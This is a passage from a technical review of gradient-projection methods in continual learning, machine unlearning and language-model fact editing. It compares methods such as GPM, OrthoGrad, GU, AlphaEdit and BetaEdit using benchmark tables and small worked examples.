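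The researchers trained the model on ImageNet-R, which has 200 classes of objects in styles such as paintings and cartoons. The model had to choose among all the classes it had learned so far, without knowing which task an image came from. The table shows final accuracy when they divided the classes into different numbers of tasks and ran CoSO with and without the projection.

| | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
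|---|---|---|---|
| Without projection | 79.4% | 75.9% | 69.8% |
| With projection | 82.4% | 80.7% | 78.3% |
| Gain in points | 3.0 | 4.8 | 8.5 |

This is good evidence for projection because the rest of the method stays the same and the gain grows with the length of the sequence, as expected if projection reduces interference between tasks. It also shows that projection can help without fixing each layer's outputs, since CoSO's projector acts on the output side of the gradient. In repeated runs, CoSO beat the best competing method by 2.4 to 3.2 points on ImageNet-R. Its lead was smaller on CIFAR-100 (88.8 against 88.1 percent) and on DomainNet, a set of images in six styles (74.3 against 73.2 percent).

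*Memory-Free Continual Learning with Null Space Adaptation for Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models* (2025) presents NuSA-CL, a method that works without the pretraining data. It restricts updates to directions in which the current weight matrix has small singular values. The experiments trained CLIP on 11 image datasets in turn. CLIP matches images with text, so it can classify images from datasets it has not trained on. The table shows accuracy on datasets before CLIP trained on them, which measures its general ability, and accuracy on all 11 after training on the last one.

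| Method | Extra storage | Datasets not yet learned | All datasets at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | None | 44.6% | 77.3% |
| LoRA | None | 63.9% | 79.9% |
| NuSA-CL | None | 68.6% | 82.8% |
| InfLoRA | 9 MB | 66.2% | 83.6% |
| MoE-Adapters | 4.8 GB | 68.9% | 85.0% |

InfLoRA restricts LoRA updates using stored directions from old tasks, and MoE-Adapters adds new modules to the model. At the end of the task sequence, InfLoRA did slightly better than NuSA-CL on the datasets, while NuSA-CL preserved more of CLIP's general ability. This would be expected if measurements from old tasks mainly protect those tasks, while the structure of the weights also reflects pretraining. But with only five training examples per class, NuSA-CL did better on both measures.

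NuSA-CL also trained 1.5 million parameters, about a tenth of LoRA's 15.7 million. A smaller update might preserve more of CLIP's abilities regardless of its directions, so the comparison doesn't show how much the choice of directions contributed.

Singh, Dhaulakhandi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection*, project the gradient only at some steps. Their optimizer, SFAO, finds the highest cosine similarity between the new gradient and a random sample of stored gradients. It uses the new gradient unchanged if the similarity is high, projects it if the similarity is intermediate, and skips the step if the similarity is low. The method cuts memory use by 90 percent, but they tested it only on image classifiers trained from scratch.

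On five tasks of two digits each, SFAO averaged 80.5 percent accuracy, compared with 75.7 for plain SGD and 68.0 for OGD. On three scrambled-digit tasks it averaged 79.4 percent, slightly below plain SGD's 80.3. Synaptic Intelligence, which penalises changes to important weights, reached 97.0 percent on the first set of tasks and 94.3 on the second. OGD's 68.0 percent is far below the 98.8 percent that Farajtabar and colleagues reported on a similar sequence, so results on these benchmarks depend heavily on the training set-up.

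SFAO accepts a new gradient when its maximum similarity to the sampled gradients is high, but this only shows that it agrees with at least one of them. Singh and colleagues argue that it rules out conflict with all of them. Suppose the stored loss gradients are (1,0) and (−1,1), and the new gradient is (1,0). The maximum similarity is 1, so SFAO accepts the gradient. A step of (−0.1, 0) lowers the first old loss by 0.1 but raises the second by 0.1. Checking the minimum similarity would catch this conflict.

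There is less evidence from large language models. The main example is Hu and colleagues' experiment with Llama 2, described earlier, in which projection reduced forgetting.

### Comparison with replaying old data

Replay keeps some examples from earlier tasks and mixes them into later training. It is simple and doesn't block improvements on those earlier tasks. The fairest way to compare it with projection is to give both the same amount of memory. Saha and colleagues came close by letting replay store about as many numbers as GPM's bases could hold at their maximum size. For CIFAR-100, replay could store 2,000 images, or 6.1 million numbers, while GPM could store at most 5.8 million numbers and used only 55 percent of that.

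GPM beat replay by 6.7 percentage points on scrambled digits, 0.8 on CIFAR-100, 1.5 on miniImageNet and 2.9 on the five datasets. The CIFAR-100 difference is about the size of the variation between runs. On scrambled digits, the lead shrank to 1.1 points (91.7 percent against 90.6) with one pass through the data instead of five.

This comparison matches the count of stored numbers, not the bytes they take up. A colour value in an image takes one byte, while an entry in a basis usually takes four. With the same number of bytes, replay could therefore store about four times as many images, which might close the smaller gaps. However, replay is worse for privacy because it keeps the original examples.

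Replay has a clearer advantage when a model learns classes one at a time and must later choose among all of them. Each task's loss covers only one class, so training never directly compares it with the others. When Saha and colleagues taught a network the ten MNIST digits this way, GPM scored 70.7 percent. One method that trains on generated copies of old data scored 59.6 percent, but a more advanced version scored 81.8 percent. Saha and colleagues concluded that this setting probably requires some form of replay, and they suggested combining it with projection.

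Some theory also supports replay. *The Ideal Continual Learner* proves that, if all tasks share a solution, training on the new data together with stored examples brings the total expected loss close to its minimum. The error bound shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of stored examples, but it grows with the square root of the number of weights. For a modern network, the bound is therefore too loose to show how many examples are enough.

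Combining replay with gradient projection gave no clear and consistent benefit in preregistered experiments by Hess and colleagues. They used the kind of projection A-GEM uses, which removes only conflicting parts of the gradient. They were studying the "stability gap", a sharp drop in accuracy on old tasks when training on a new one begins, often followed by recovery. The drop occurred even when they replayed all the old data, so a better sample of old examples cannot remove it. They had expected projection to help by steering the weights along a path where the old loss stays low.

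FS-DGPM, a 2021 method, combines replay with scaled projection and searches for flatter minima. In Saha and Roy's comparison, it scored 74.3 percent on CIFAR-100, above replay (71.7) and GPM (72.5), but took about ten times as long to train as GPM. SGP scored higher, at 76.1 percent, without storing any old data.

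## Removing learned data without damaging the rest

Unlearning uses projection to remove what a model learned from certain training data, called the forget data. The surest way to remove the influence of the forget data is to train a new model without it, but this takes too much compute for large models. Most methods instead modify the trained model, and researchers judge the result by how closely it resembles a retrained one.

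### The usual recipe

A typical method minimises a combined loss,

L = L_f + αL_r,

where L_r is the ordinary loss on retained data and L_f falls as the model gets worse on the forget data. In the simplest version L_f is the forget data's ordinary loss with its sign reversed, so training climbs that loss while descending the retained one.

The reversed loss and the retained loss conflict because they share weights. The reversed loss has no minimum, so it keeps driving updates. The retained loss of a well-trained model starts near its minimum, so its gradient is small and does little to counter them until forgetting has already done damage.

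In the two-weight model with retained input (1,1), suppose L_f has the constant gradient (3,1) and L_r is half the squared change in the retained output. Minimizing L_f lowers the retained output, and the L_r term, weighted by α, opposes this in proportion to the drop. The two effects balance when the retained output has dropped by 2/α, which is 2 for α = 1 and 0.2 for α = 10, so a larger α reduces the damage but never eliminates it. Projection replaces the gradient (3,1) with (1,−1), which leaves the retained output unchanged and still lowers the output for the forget input (3,1).

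Newer forget losses limit how far updates push the model. Two of them, NPO and SimNPO, bound the loss and weaken the gradient as forgetting proceeds, as Xiao, Mo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning*. Both still change shared weights, so they can also be combined with projection.

### Projected-Gradient Unlearning

Hoang, Rana and colleagues (2023), in *Learn to Unlearn for Deep Neural Networks*, adapted the activation-based projection of continual learning to image classifiers. Their method, Projected-Gradient Unlearning (PGU), does not need the retained data when a deletion request arrives:

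1. After the original training, compute RRᵀ for each layer, where the columns of R are the activations entering that layer for the whole training set. Store its eigenvectors and eigenvalues.
2. When a request arrives, run the forget data through the network and subtract their contribution: R_rR_rᵀ = RRᵀ − R_fR_fᵀ.
3. Decompose the result and keep the strongest directions as the basis U.
4. Train on the forget data to lower the probability of their true class, multiplying each layer's gradient by I − UUᵀ.
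5. Stop when accuracy on the forget data has fallen to the accuracy on a separate validation set.

The threshold in step 3 applies to the sum of the singular values, not the sum of their squares (the energy), so it protects more directions than an energy threshold would. In the earlier example with seven singular values, it takes six directions to reach 95 percent of the sum but only three to reach 95 percent of the energy.

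In one experiment, Hoang and colleagues removed the influence of 500 aeroplane images from a classifier trained on CIFAR10. They compared PGU with full retraining, retraining only the last three layers, and SCRUB, which trains the model to depart from its original outputs on the data to be forgotten and match them on the retained data.

| | Retrained | PGU | SCRUB | Last three layers retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
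| Error on retained images | 0.04% | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0.06% |
| Error on forget images | 9.28% | 9.92% | 10.45% | 0.12% |
| Error on test images | 9.78% | 9.86% | 10.26% | 10.13% |
| Time in seconds | 1,021 | 88 | 321 | 821 |

The match on forget images is partly built in, because step 5 stops when the model does about as well on them as on other unseen images, which is also how a retrained model performs. The retained and test errors are better evidence, and PGU barely changed either. But the comparison doesn't include PGU without the projection, so the loss function or early stopping may explain some of the result.

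PGU also handled four successive requests to forget 1,000 images each. After the last request, its test error was 9.8 percent, the same as for retraining, but its error on the forget images had gradually risen to 11.3 percent, compared with 9.7 percent for retraining.

### OrthoGrad

PGU needs statistics from the entire training set, which users of a released model rarely have. Shamsian and colleagues designed OrthoGrad for a small retained set. Each step works as follows:

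1. Compute the average loss gradient g_u on a batch of forget examples.
2. Use QR decomposition to remove from g_u its projection onto the span of the individual gradients in a retained batch. This leaves g_u⊥.
3. Update the weights by −η(αḡ_r − (1 − α)g_u⊥), where ḡ_r is the average retained gradient.

The earlier speech recognition comparison showed why separate gradients work better than an average. Training only LoRA adapters and mixing in the retained gradient ḡ_r improved the results further. The table shows the share of words that Whisper-Tiny transcribed wrongly after forgetting one speaker, averaged over five speakers.

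| Version | General test set | New recordings of the forgotten speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 11.1% | 10.1% |
| Projection only | 26.9% | 96.4% |
| With LoRA | 16.4% | 81.2% |
| With LoRA and the retained gradient | 14.0% | 98.5% |

With GDR-GMA, which projects conflicting average gradients, the model got 32.5 percent of words wrong on the general test set. With a method that combines gradient ascent and descent without projection, it got 85.9 percent wrong, and SCRUB ruined the model completely.

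The retained gradient probably helps because each projection covers only one batch. In experiments on ImageNet, the retained set had 10,000 images and each batch had 128 or 256, so a given image was included in the projection only once every 39 to 78 steps and had no direct protection in between. The best values of α for images were 0.8 and 0.9, which give the retained gradient four to nine times the weight of the forgetting gradient. Ordinary training on retained data is therefore a substantial part of OrthoGrad.

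Making a vision transformer forget 5,000 random ImageNet images lowered its test accuracy from 81.1 percent to 78.2 percent with OrthoGrad and to 75.5 percent with GDR-GMA. Projection had less of an advantage when the model had to forget a whole class. In that test, the transformer's accuracy was 80.7 percent with OrthoGrad and 80.9 percent with SSD, which shrinks the weights that Fisher information links to the forget data. On the smaller ResNet-18, accuracy was 67.3 percent with OrthoGrad and 69.1 percent with SSD.

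### Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning

In *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced GU, a projection step that can be added to existing unlearning methods for language models. They prove that an update leaves every retained loss unchanged to first order exactly when it is perpendicular to every retained gradient. This guarantee is familiar for ordinary perpendicularity, but they measure angles in the optimizer's geometry, replacing u·v with uᵀHv, where the matrix H comes from Adam's separate scales for each weight.

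The optimizer's geometry determines which permitted direction is steepest, but not which directions are permitted, because the first-order change in a loss is always the ordinary dot product of its gradient and the actual step. The theorem is consistent with this only if the gradients are first converted to the optimizer's geometry, as H⁻¹∇L.

The published GU algorithm does not quite make the final step perpendicular to the retained gradient. Suppose the retained gradient is (1,1), the forget gradient is (3,1), and Adam divides the coordinates by 1 and 0.5. GU divides both gradients by these scales, giving (1,2) and (3,2), then removes the projection of the second onto the first, leaving (1.6,−0.8). It then undoes the scaling and passes the result to Adam, which applies the scaling again. Ignoring momentum, the step is a multiple of (1.6,−0.8), whose dot product with (1,1) is 0.8. Without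 the projection it would be 5, so GU removes most of the interference but not all of it. If GU used the square roots of Adam's scales for the projection instead, the step would be along (1.33,−1.33), which is exactly perpendicular to (1,1).

An optional rule causes a second problem. It is meant to restore part of the forget gradient inside the protected subspace where doing so lowers the retained loss. As printed, however, the rule picks directions in which the forget and retained gradients have opposite signs, so moving down the forget gradient there raises the retained loss. The experiments are therefore evidence about the whole procedure more than about the theorem.

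Zhou and colleagues used three benchmarks. TOFU has 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, whom the model can't have learned about anywhere else. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them and then try to make it forget 1, 5 or 10 percent. MUSE uses real books and news articles, and tests whether the model still copies the text verbatim, answers questions about it, or shows signs of having been trained on it. WMDP has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. After unlearning, a model should do badly on these questions but keep its general ability.

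The main measure on TOFU was extraction strength, which is higher the more easily a model reproduces an answer it was trained on. The table covers a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained to forget 5 percent of the authors. GradDiff simply combines gradient ascent and descent, while UNDIAL and WGA modify the outputs or labels used in training.

| Forget loss | Retained authors, without GU | Retained authors, with GU | Forgotten authors, without GU | Forgotten authors, with GU |
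|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.227 | 0.312 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| NPO | 0.145 | 0.133 | 0.060 | 0.063 |
| SimNPO | 0.607 | 0.798 | 0.247 | 0.109 |
| UNDIAL | 0.324 | 0.764 | 0.047 | 0.042 |
| WGA | 0.606 | 0.616 | 0.033 | 0.033 |

Before unlearning, the model scored 0.846 on the retained authors and 0.887 on the others. GU improved retention in 66 of the 72 combinations of model, share of data to forget and loss, and it improved a composite score of general usefulness in 62. It improved forgetting in 38, left it unchanged in 13 and weakened it in 21.

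GU sometimes strengthens forgetting, even though removing part of the forget gradient can't speed up forgetting to first order. One possible reason is that GU also restricts the gradient from the retained data to the protected subspace, which leaves it less able to undo forgetting outside that subspace. The gain doesn't depend on representing retained knowledge in detail. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter model, GU lowered SimNPO's extraction strength on forgotten authors from 0.28 to 0.12 whether the basis had 1, 8 or 32 directions.

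On the books in MUSE, adding GU to SimNPO lowered extraction strength from 0.141 to 0.081 and raised ROUGE, a measure of overlap with the correct answers, from 0.510 to 0.598 on retained questions. On the news articles, extraction strength fell from 0.178 to 0.096, with almost no change in ROUGE. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, SimNPO alone lowered accuracy only from 44.5 to 41.9 percent, and adding GU lowered it to 41.8.

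Zhou and colleagues did not run PGU or OrthoGrad as baselines because they considered faithful versions too computationally demanding or unsuitable for large language models. GU added at most 3 percent to training time, partly because it applies its projection only to the last few blocks and the output layers.

### Constraining activations or adapters

Several methods from 2026 constrain the model itself instead of the gradient. In *Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace*, which takes this approach furthest, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2026) freeze an image classifier and insert a projector UUᵀ just before its last layer. Their method, LOFT, chooses U to preserve as much variation as possible in the retained features and as little as possible in the forget features. It needs only the covariance matrix of each set of features, and both can be computed in a single pass through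 the data.

LOFT cut test accuracy on 4 forgotten classes out of 200 to 0.5 percent. Accuracy on the other classes was 74.3 percent, compared with 75.4 percent for a retrained model. Optimising U took 0.24 seconds once the features were available, while retraining took 858 seconds. Plain gradient ascent combined with training on the retained images came closer to the retrained model overall, but took 218 seconds. On the larger ImageNet, forgetting one class with LOFT left 69.4 percent accuracy on the others, compared with 75.7 percent for retraining and 71.4 percent for gradient ascent on the forget data alone.

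Xiao and colleagues' method, ReGLU, trains a LoRA addition BA to a language model's weights. It initializes B along the directions in which the layer's outputs vary most for forget data relative to retained data. During training, a penalty ‖BᵀP‖² pushes the columns of B away from the main directions of the retained outputs, for which P is a basis. Like CoSO's projector, the penalty acts on the output side, so it limits the directions in which retained outputs can change but does not prevent them from changing.

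*Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) constrains the adapter's input to (I − UUᵀ)x, where U spans the main directions of the retained activations. The adapter therefore adds nothing to the layer's output for any input inside that subspace, however training changes its weights. This also avoids the problem with Adam, because the projector is part of the model rather than a step before the optimizer.

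Adapters can also keep successive deletions separate. *Orthogonal Subspace Projection for Continual Machine Unlearning via SVD-Based LoRA* (2026) restricts each new adapter to directions that earlier ones did not use. It applies this constraint throughout training, on the grounds that projecting an adapter after training can move it away from a good solution and severely weaken forgetting.

These results do not show whether such constraints work better than gradient projection. LOFT's main comparisons are with gradient ascent, random relabelling and similar methods, and ReGLU's are with other ways of training LoRA adapters. Neither set includes PGU, OrthoGrad or GU.

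### When forget and retained data overlap

Zhou and colleagues argue that projection does not weaken forgetting, because the projected step still lowers the forget loss unless the forget gradient lies entirely in the protected subspace. But projection can slow forgetting. At a fixed learning rate, it multiplies the first-order decrease in forget loss by the fraction of the forget gradient's squared norm that lies outside the subspace.

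On CIFAR10, Shamsian and colleagues found that the projected gradient had on average 0.24 of its original length when the model forgot a class and 0.23 when it forgot random images, which leaves 5 to 6 percent of the energy (squared length). Matching the first-order progress of an unprojected step would take a learning rate about 17 times as high. The step would then be about four times as long and, with similar curvature, its second-order side effects would be about 17 times as large. When the gradients for the forgotten and retained data overlap strongly, projection can therefore slow forgetting or, if the learning rate is raised to compensate, allow side effects on the retained data.

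Hoang and colleagues found a case where the overlap was too great. They swapped the labels of some CIFAR10 images between pairs of classes, such as cats and dogs, and then used unlearning to repair the classifier. The repair had to change how the network treated mislabelled cats without affecting correctly labelled ones, and they found that plain projection made the repair less effective. In the last layer they switched to TRGP, the continual-learning method that lets a new task reuse protected weights in modified form. With half of the 50,000 training images mislabelled, this raised test accuracy from 45.4 to 83.1 percent, compared with 86.9 percent from training on only the clean half.

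In language models, the clearest trade-off appeared on WMDP. WGA without GU lowered accuracy to 24.6 percent on the cybersecurity questions and 25.5 percent on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, both about the level of guessing. With GU, MMLU accuracy recovered to 55.0 percent, but cybersecurity accuracy also rose to 38.2 percent, regaining about two thirds of what it had lost through unlearning.

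LOFT has the same difficulty, although it does not project gradients. When the images to be forgotten were 1,000 random ones from all 200 classes, test accuracy fell to 68.1 percent, compared with 75.0 percent for a retrained model. Fang and colleagues note that the features of forgotten and retained images are much less clearly separated when both come from the same classes.

*Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (2026) describes methods that project updates only when the forget and retained gradients conflict. This softer rule, like A-GEM's in continual learning, can save some of the progress that would be lost by always projecting.

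A model can also still classify some of the forget data correctly after successful unlearning. A CIFAR10 model retrained without a random set of images classifies 82 percent of them correctly, because it learns the same classes from the remaining images. Unlearning should remove only what the model learned from the forget data alone, so a projection works as intended when it preserves what the model can also learn from the remaining data.

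### Removal or suppression

A low score on forget data can mean that the information is gone or only that it no longer appears in the model's output. When Hoang and colleagues retrained the last layers without the removed images, the classifier got only 0.12 percent of those images wrong, against 9.28 percent for full retraining. The earlier layers still held enough information to recognise almost all of them.

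Comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one can reveal both too little forgetting and too much. In the TOFU table, GradDiff and WGA reached an extraction strength of 0.033 on forgotten authors, half the 0.066 that the same Llama model scored before it had seen any of the authors. This suggests that unlearning trained the model to avoid the answers, which is itself a trace of the forget data.

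OrthoGrad's unlearning looks less complete under this comparison than its forget accuracy suggests. Shamsian and colleagues stopped training when accuracy on the forget images reached the original model's test accuracy. The table shows the result of forgetting random CIFAR10 images with all the remaining training data available. DUCK, another unlearning method, moves the features of forget images towards those of other classes.

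| | Forget images | Test images | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 96.4% | 82.0% | 14.4 |
| Retrained model | 82.1% | 82.6% | −0.5 |
| DUCK | 81.7% | 82.0% | −0.3 |
| OrthoGrad | 81.4% | 73.3% | 8.0 |

OrthoGrad met its target, but test accuracy also fell, so the model was still 8 points more accurate on the images it was supposed to forget than on new ones. On ImageNet, the gap was 2 to 3 points.

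Membership attacks test for such traces by predicting from a model's outputs whether the model trained on a given example. Hoang and colleagues trained one on the outputs of 50 original and 50 retrained models. In a single run, it scored 0.64 before unlearning and 0.53 after PGU, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Shamsian and colleagues report a membership score for only one class-forgetting experiment, with a large spread and no value for a retrained model. They warn that a very low score can also mean that unlearning has ruined the model.

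The evidence on GU is mixed. On TOFU, it raised SimNPO's privacy score from 0.40 to 0.65, with the same model and forget share as in the table. A score of 1 means that attacks give the same results as on a model trained without the forget data. On the news articles in MUSE, the leakage score, which is ideally 0, was −99.8 before unlearning and −99.9 after, with or without GU. The attack found the training articles as easily as before, even though extraction strength had fallen by about two thirds.

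Individual answers can also reveal the association. The correct answer to a question about one invented author's first book was *Manual of Mineralogy*. After unlearning with GU, the model answered with a made-up guide to geology and minerals. Zhou and colleagues present this as true forgetting, but the question doesn't mention geology or minerals, so the model still appeared to connect the author with them.

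ReGLU's evaluation on TOFU statistically compares unlearned models with retrained ones. The score is a logarithm, and the best possible value is 0. When the task was to remove 10 percent of TOFU's authors from Llama-2-7B, the original model scored −16.9. Adding ReGLU raised the score from −16.6 to −1.1 with one forget loss, but only from −13.8 to −13.3 with another.

LOFT matched the retrained model on membership tests, both for whole classes and for random images. But it doesn't change the original weights, so anyone who has the model can delete the projector and recover everything. It is therefore better suited to a service that keeps its weights private than to a model for public release.

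A harder test is whether an attacker can recover the rest of the removed knowledge by fine-tuning the unlearned model on a little related data. The two-weight model shows why projection may be vulnerable to this. Forgetting moved the weights only along (1,−1). If the attacker trains on the original answers for the retained input (1,1) and one related forget input, such as (2,0), only the original weights fit both. The model then also recovers its answer for (3,1), which the attacker never used. In a large network, many other weights could fit the attacker's data, so full recovery isn't certain, but a change confined to a few directions may take few examples to reverse.

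*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) aims to prevent such recovery. It removes the mean and the strongest principal directions from a model's internal representations and works with the weaker ones. Projecting updates away from retained activations also pushes forgetting towards directions that are weak in ordinary use, so it might offer some of the same protection. The experiments on PGU, OrthoGrad and GU did not fine-tune the unlearned models on related data to test this.

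## Changing single facts in a language model

Fact editing changes a language model's answer to one question, such as which city a landmark is in, without retraining the model. Many editors calculate the change to a weight matrix directly, so researchers can project the finished update, and no optimizer rescales it afterwards. This also makes it easy to test the projection's effect by removing it. When researchers removed it from AlphaEdit, the best-known method of this kind, most scores changed little.

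### Facts as keys and values

Each transformer layer contains a feed-forward block with two weight matrices. Fact-editing methods treat the second matrix, W, as a memory. The first matrix turns the subject of a sentence into an activation k, called the key. W then turns the key into an output v = Wk, called the value, which carries the model's stored information about the subject.

To make a model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, an editing method records the key at the last token of "Eiffel Tower". It then uses gradient descent to find a value that would make the model answer "Rome", and looks for a change Δ to the layer's weights W that makes the layer produce that value. For several facts, the keys form the columns of a matrix K₁ and the values form the columns of V₁. The change needed in the layer's output is R = V₁ − WK₁.

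The editor also has keys K₀ for knowledge it should preserve, usually taken from encyclopedia text. MEMIT, an editor from 2022, protects this knowledge with a penalty. Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, give its objective in a form equivalent to minimizing

‖ΔK₁ − R‖² + λ₀‖ΔK₀‖².

The first term is small when the layer produces the new values, and the second is small when its outputs for the preserved keys stay the same. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution:

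Δ = RK₁ᵀ(K₁K₁ᵀ + λ₀K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹.

Researchers usually report three scores, which Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, define as follows:

- Efficacy is the share of edits for which the model finds the new answer more likely than the old one, given the prompt used for the edit.
- Generalisation is the same share for paraphrases of that prompt.
- Specificity is the share of prompts about related subjects for which the correct answer is still more likely than the new one. After the Eiffel Tower edit, for example, the Louvre should still be in Paris.

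Each score compares only two answers, so a model whose output has become incoherent can still score about 50 percent. The main benchmarks are CounterFact, which replaces true facts with false ones, and ZsRE, a set of questions with paraphrases.

### How AlphaEdit works

*AlphaEdit* (2024) replaces MEMIT's penalty on preserved keys with a projection. The eigenvectors of the covariance K₀K₀ᵀ of those keys with eigenvalues above a threshold (0.01 in the paper, 0.02 in the released code) form the basis U of the protected subspace. The projector P = I − UUᵀ keeps the remaining directions.

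If the remaining directions all have eigenvalues of exactly zero, they are perpendicular to every preserved key, so PK₀ = 0. An edit of the form Δ = BP, where B is any matrix of the right size, then gives ΔK₀ = BPK₀ = 0, however large the edit is.

AlphaEdit chooses B to minimise

‖BPK₁ − R‖² + ‖BPKₚ‖² + λ‖BP‖²,

where Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits. The middle term, called the history term, discourages changes to those edits, and the last term limits the size of the new one. The solution is

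Δ = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + λI)⁻¹.

AlphaEdit's performance could therefore come from the projection, the history term or the size penalty.

In the two-weight example from the start, the preserved key is (1,1) and the new key is (3,1). Without a size penalty, the projected edit that raises the new key's output by 1 is (0.5, −0.5). It is 2.2 times as long as the shortest unprojected edit, (0.3, 0.1).

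AlphaEdit won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference, according to NUS Computing's *Up-to-date AI Without the Side Effects*. Its main experiments made 2,000 edits in batches of 100. Suresh and Hariharan (2026) later reran the released code in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*. The table gives the CounterFact scores in percent.

| Model | Result | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
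|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Before editing | 7.8 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| | Original paper | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
| | Reproduction | 99.3 | 93.4 | 69.0 |
| GPT2-XL | Before editing | 22.1 | 24.5 | 78.1 |
| | Original paper | 99.5 | 94.0 | 66.4 |
| | Reproduction | 99.5 | 94.6 | 66.1 |
| GPT-J | Before editing | 15.7 | 18.1 | 83.4 |
| | Original paper | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 |
| | Reproduction | 99.8 | 96.1 | 75.7 |

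AlphaEdit stored nearly all the new facts, but specificity fell by 8 to 22 points in the original results. One likely reason is that related subjects have keys similar to the edited subject's key. A general sample of text may represent those keys poorly, so the projector doesn't protect them from the edit.

### Leakage over thousands of edits

Liu and colleagues measured leakage directly as

‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖,

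where V₀ holds the layer's original outputs for the preserved keys and Δ is the sum of all edits so far. Over 2,000 sequential CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit's leakage grew steadily and often exceeded MEMIT's. The cause is that K₀K₀ᵀ usually has no eigenvalues of exactly zero, so the directions AlphaEdit treats as free still carry some of the preserved keys.

The length of the update limits how much harm this can do. If K₀K₀ᵀ is an average over the preserved keys and τ is the threshold, the mean squared change in the layer's outputs is at most τ‖Δ‖². Projection tends to make successful edits longer, which raises this bound. In the example, suppose (0.05, −0.05) is also a preserved key. Its direction has an eigenvalue of 0.005, which is below the threshold, so AlphaEdit does not project it out. The projected edit changes the output for this key by 0.05, compared with 0.01 for the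 shortest edit. A real layer has thousands of directions with eigenvalues below the threshold. MEMIT's penalty covers them too, which may explain how an editor without a projector can change preserved outputs less than one with a projector.

Liu and colleagues then compared the methods over longer runs, making one edit at a time and giving every method in the table a history term. They used a stricter measure of efficacy, which counts an edit as successful only if the new answer is the model's top choice. The table shows efficacy on CounterFact in percent.

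| Model | Edits | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | BetaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5,000 | 87.1 | 0 | 89.0 |
| | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5,000 | 85.3 | 0 | 90.3 |
| | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 78.5 |
| GPT-J | 5,000 | 74.5 | 95.9 | 96.6 |
| | 10,000 | 27.2 | 82.6 | 86.0 |

AlphaEdit failed earlier than MEMIT on two models but lasted much longer on GPT-J, so a fixed projector can help or hurt depending on the model. The two methods use different penalties, which makes it hard to attribute the differences to the projector alone.

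Liu and colleagues' method, BetaEdit, restores MEMIT's penalty on preserved keys. It also recomputes the projector periodically, for example every 1,000 edits, so that the protected subspace includes the keys of earlier edits. Efficacy after 5,000 edits to Llama-3-8B was 89.0 percent with both changes and zero with either one removed. Adding the recomputed projector to MEMIT also kept it working through 10,000 edits. This is good evidence that projection can help if the protected subspace is updated as edits accumulate.

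The history term matters at least as much. In one test on Llama-3-8B, efficacy after 2,000 edits was 95.6 percent with the term and zero without it. Liu and colleagues explain that the term steers each edit away from earlier keys, which keeps the edits from reinforcing one another and reduces the total weight change. Their proof assumes that no two edits change the weights in opposing directions.

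Making each edit smaller worked less well. Liu and colleagues tried doubling MEMIT's penalty on preserved keys and, separately, replacing the earlier keys in the history term with random ones. Both limited the total weight change somewhat but weakened editing, so the directions of the edits matter as well as their size.

The history term also requires different facts to have different keys. When Liu and colleagues took the key from the last token of the prompt instead of the subject, efficacy on Llama-3-8B was 54.7 percent after 300 edits, compared with 96.8 percent with keys from the subject. Many prompts end in the same word, such as "is", so their edits use the same key and conflict. Several edits to one subject can cause the same problem.

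### Which of AlphaEdit's claims held up

Suresh and Hariharan's reproduction confirmed the main editing scores, but it gave only partial support to the four broader claims they tested:

- *Editing leaves preserved knowledge unaffected.* This held only in part. Specificity on ZsRE stayed about the same after 2,000 edits, but on CounterFact it fell by about as much as in the original paper.
- *The protection carries over to other model designs.* This did not hold in general. AlphaEdit worked well on Qwen2.5-3B and the smaller Llama 3.2 models but failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2.
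- *The protection lasts well beyond the original number of edits.* This did not hold. Efficacy was 48 to 49 percent on all four models after 5,000 edits, about the level of guessing.
- *Edited models still write coherent, correct text.* Suresh and Hariharan could not reproduce this result.

The Phi-3 failure is weak evidence about AlphaEdit, because the unedited model already scored 46 percent on efficacy, when a working model should strongly prefer the old answers. The Gemma-2 result is more informative. Efficacy on CounterFact was still only 45 percent after Suresh and Hariharan corrected a tokenisation error. They suspect the cause is a normalisation step that Gemma-2 applies after the feed-forward block. This step could disrupt the calculation of the target values, but it would not affect ΔK₀ = 0, which concerns the output of W itself.

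In the long runs, efficacy rose between 5,000 and 10,000 edits, from 48 to 98 percent on GPT-J and from 49 to 69 percent on Llama-3-8B. More edits would not normally repair a damaged model, and Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the evaluation was at fault. Liu and colleagues report 95.9 percent for GPT-J at 5,000 edits, which adds to the doubt about the evaluation.

Other tests show the eventual damage to Llama-3-8B more clearly. General ability was largely stable up to 3,000 edits, as in the original paper. But by 10,000 edits, the model's score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, had fallen from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 out of 1. Its score on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones, dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits.

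The text-quality result partly reflects a measurement problem. The original paper reported a consistency score of 32.4 for Llama-3-8B after editing. The reproduction found 3.4, but the unedited model scored only 3.6 in the same set-up. Replacing the code that generated the text appeared to fix the score for unedited models, but edited models still produced incoherent text, and the cause is unknown.

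### What the projector contributes

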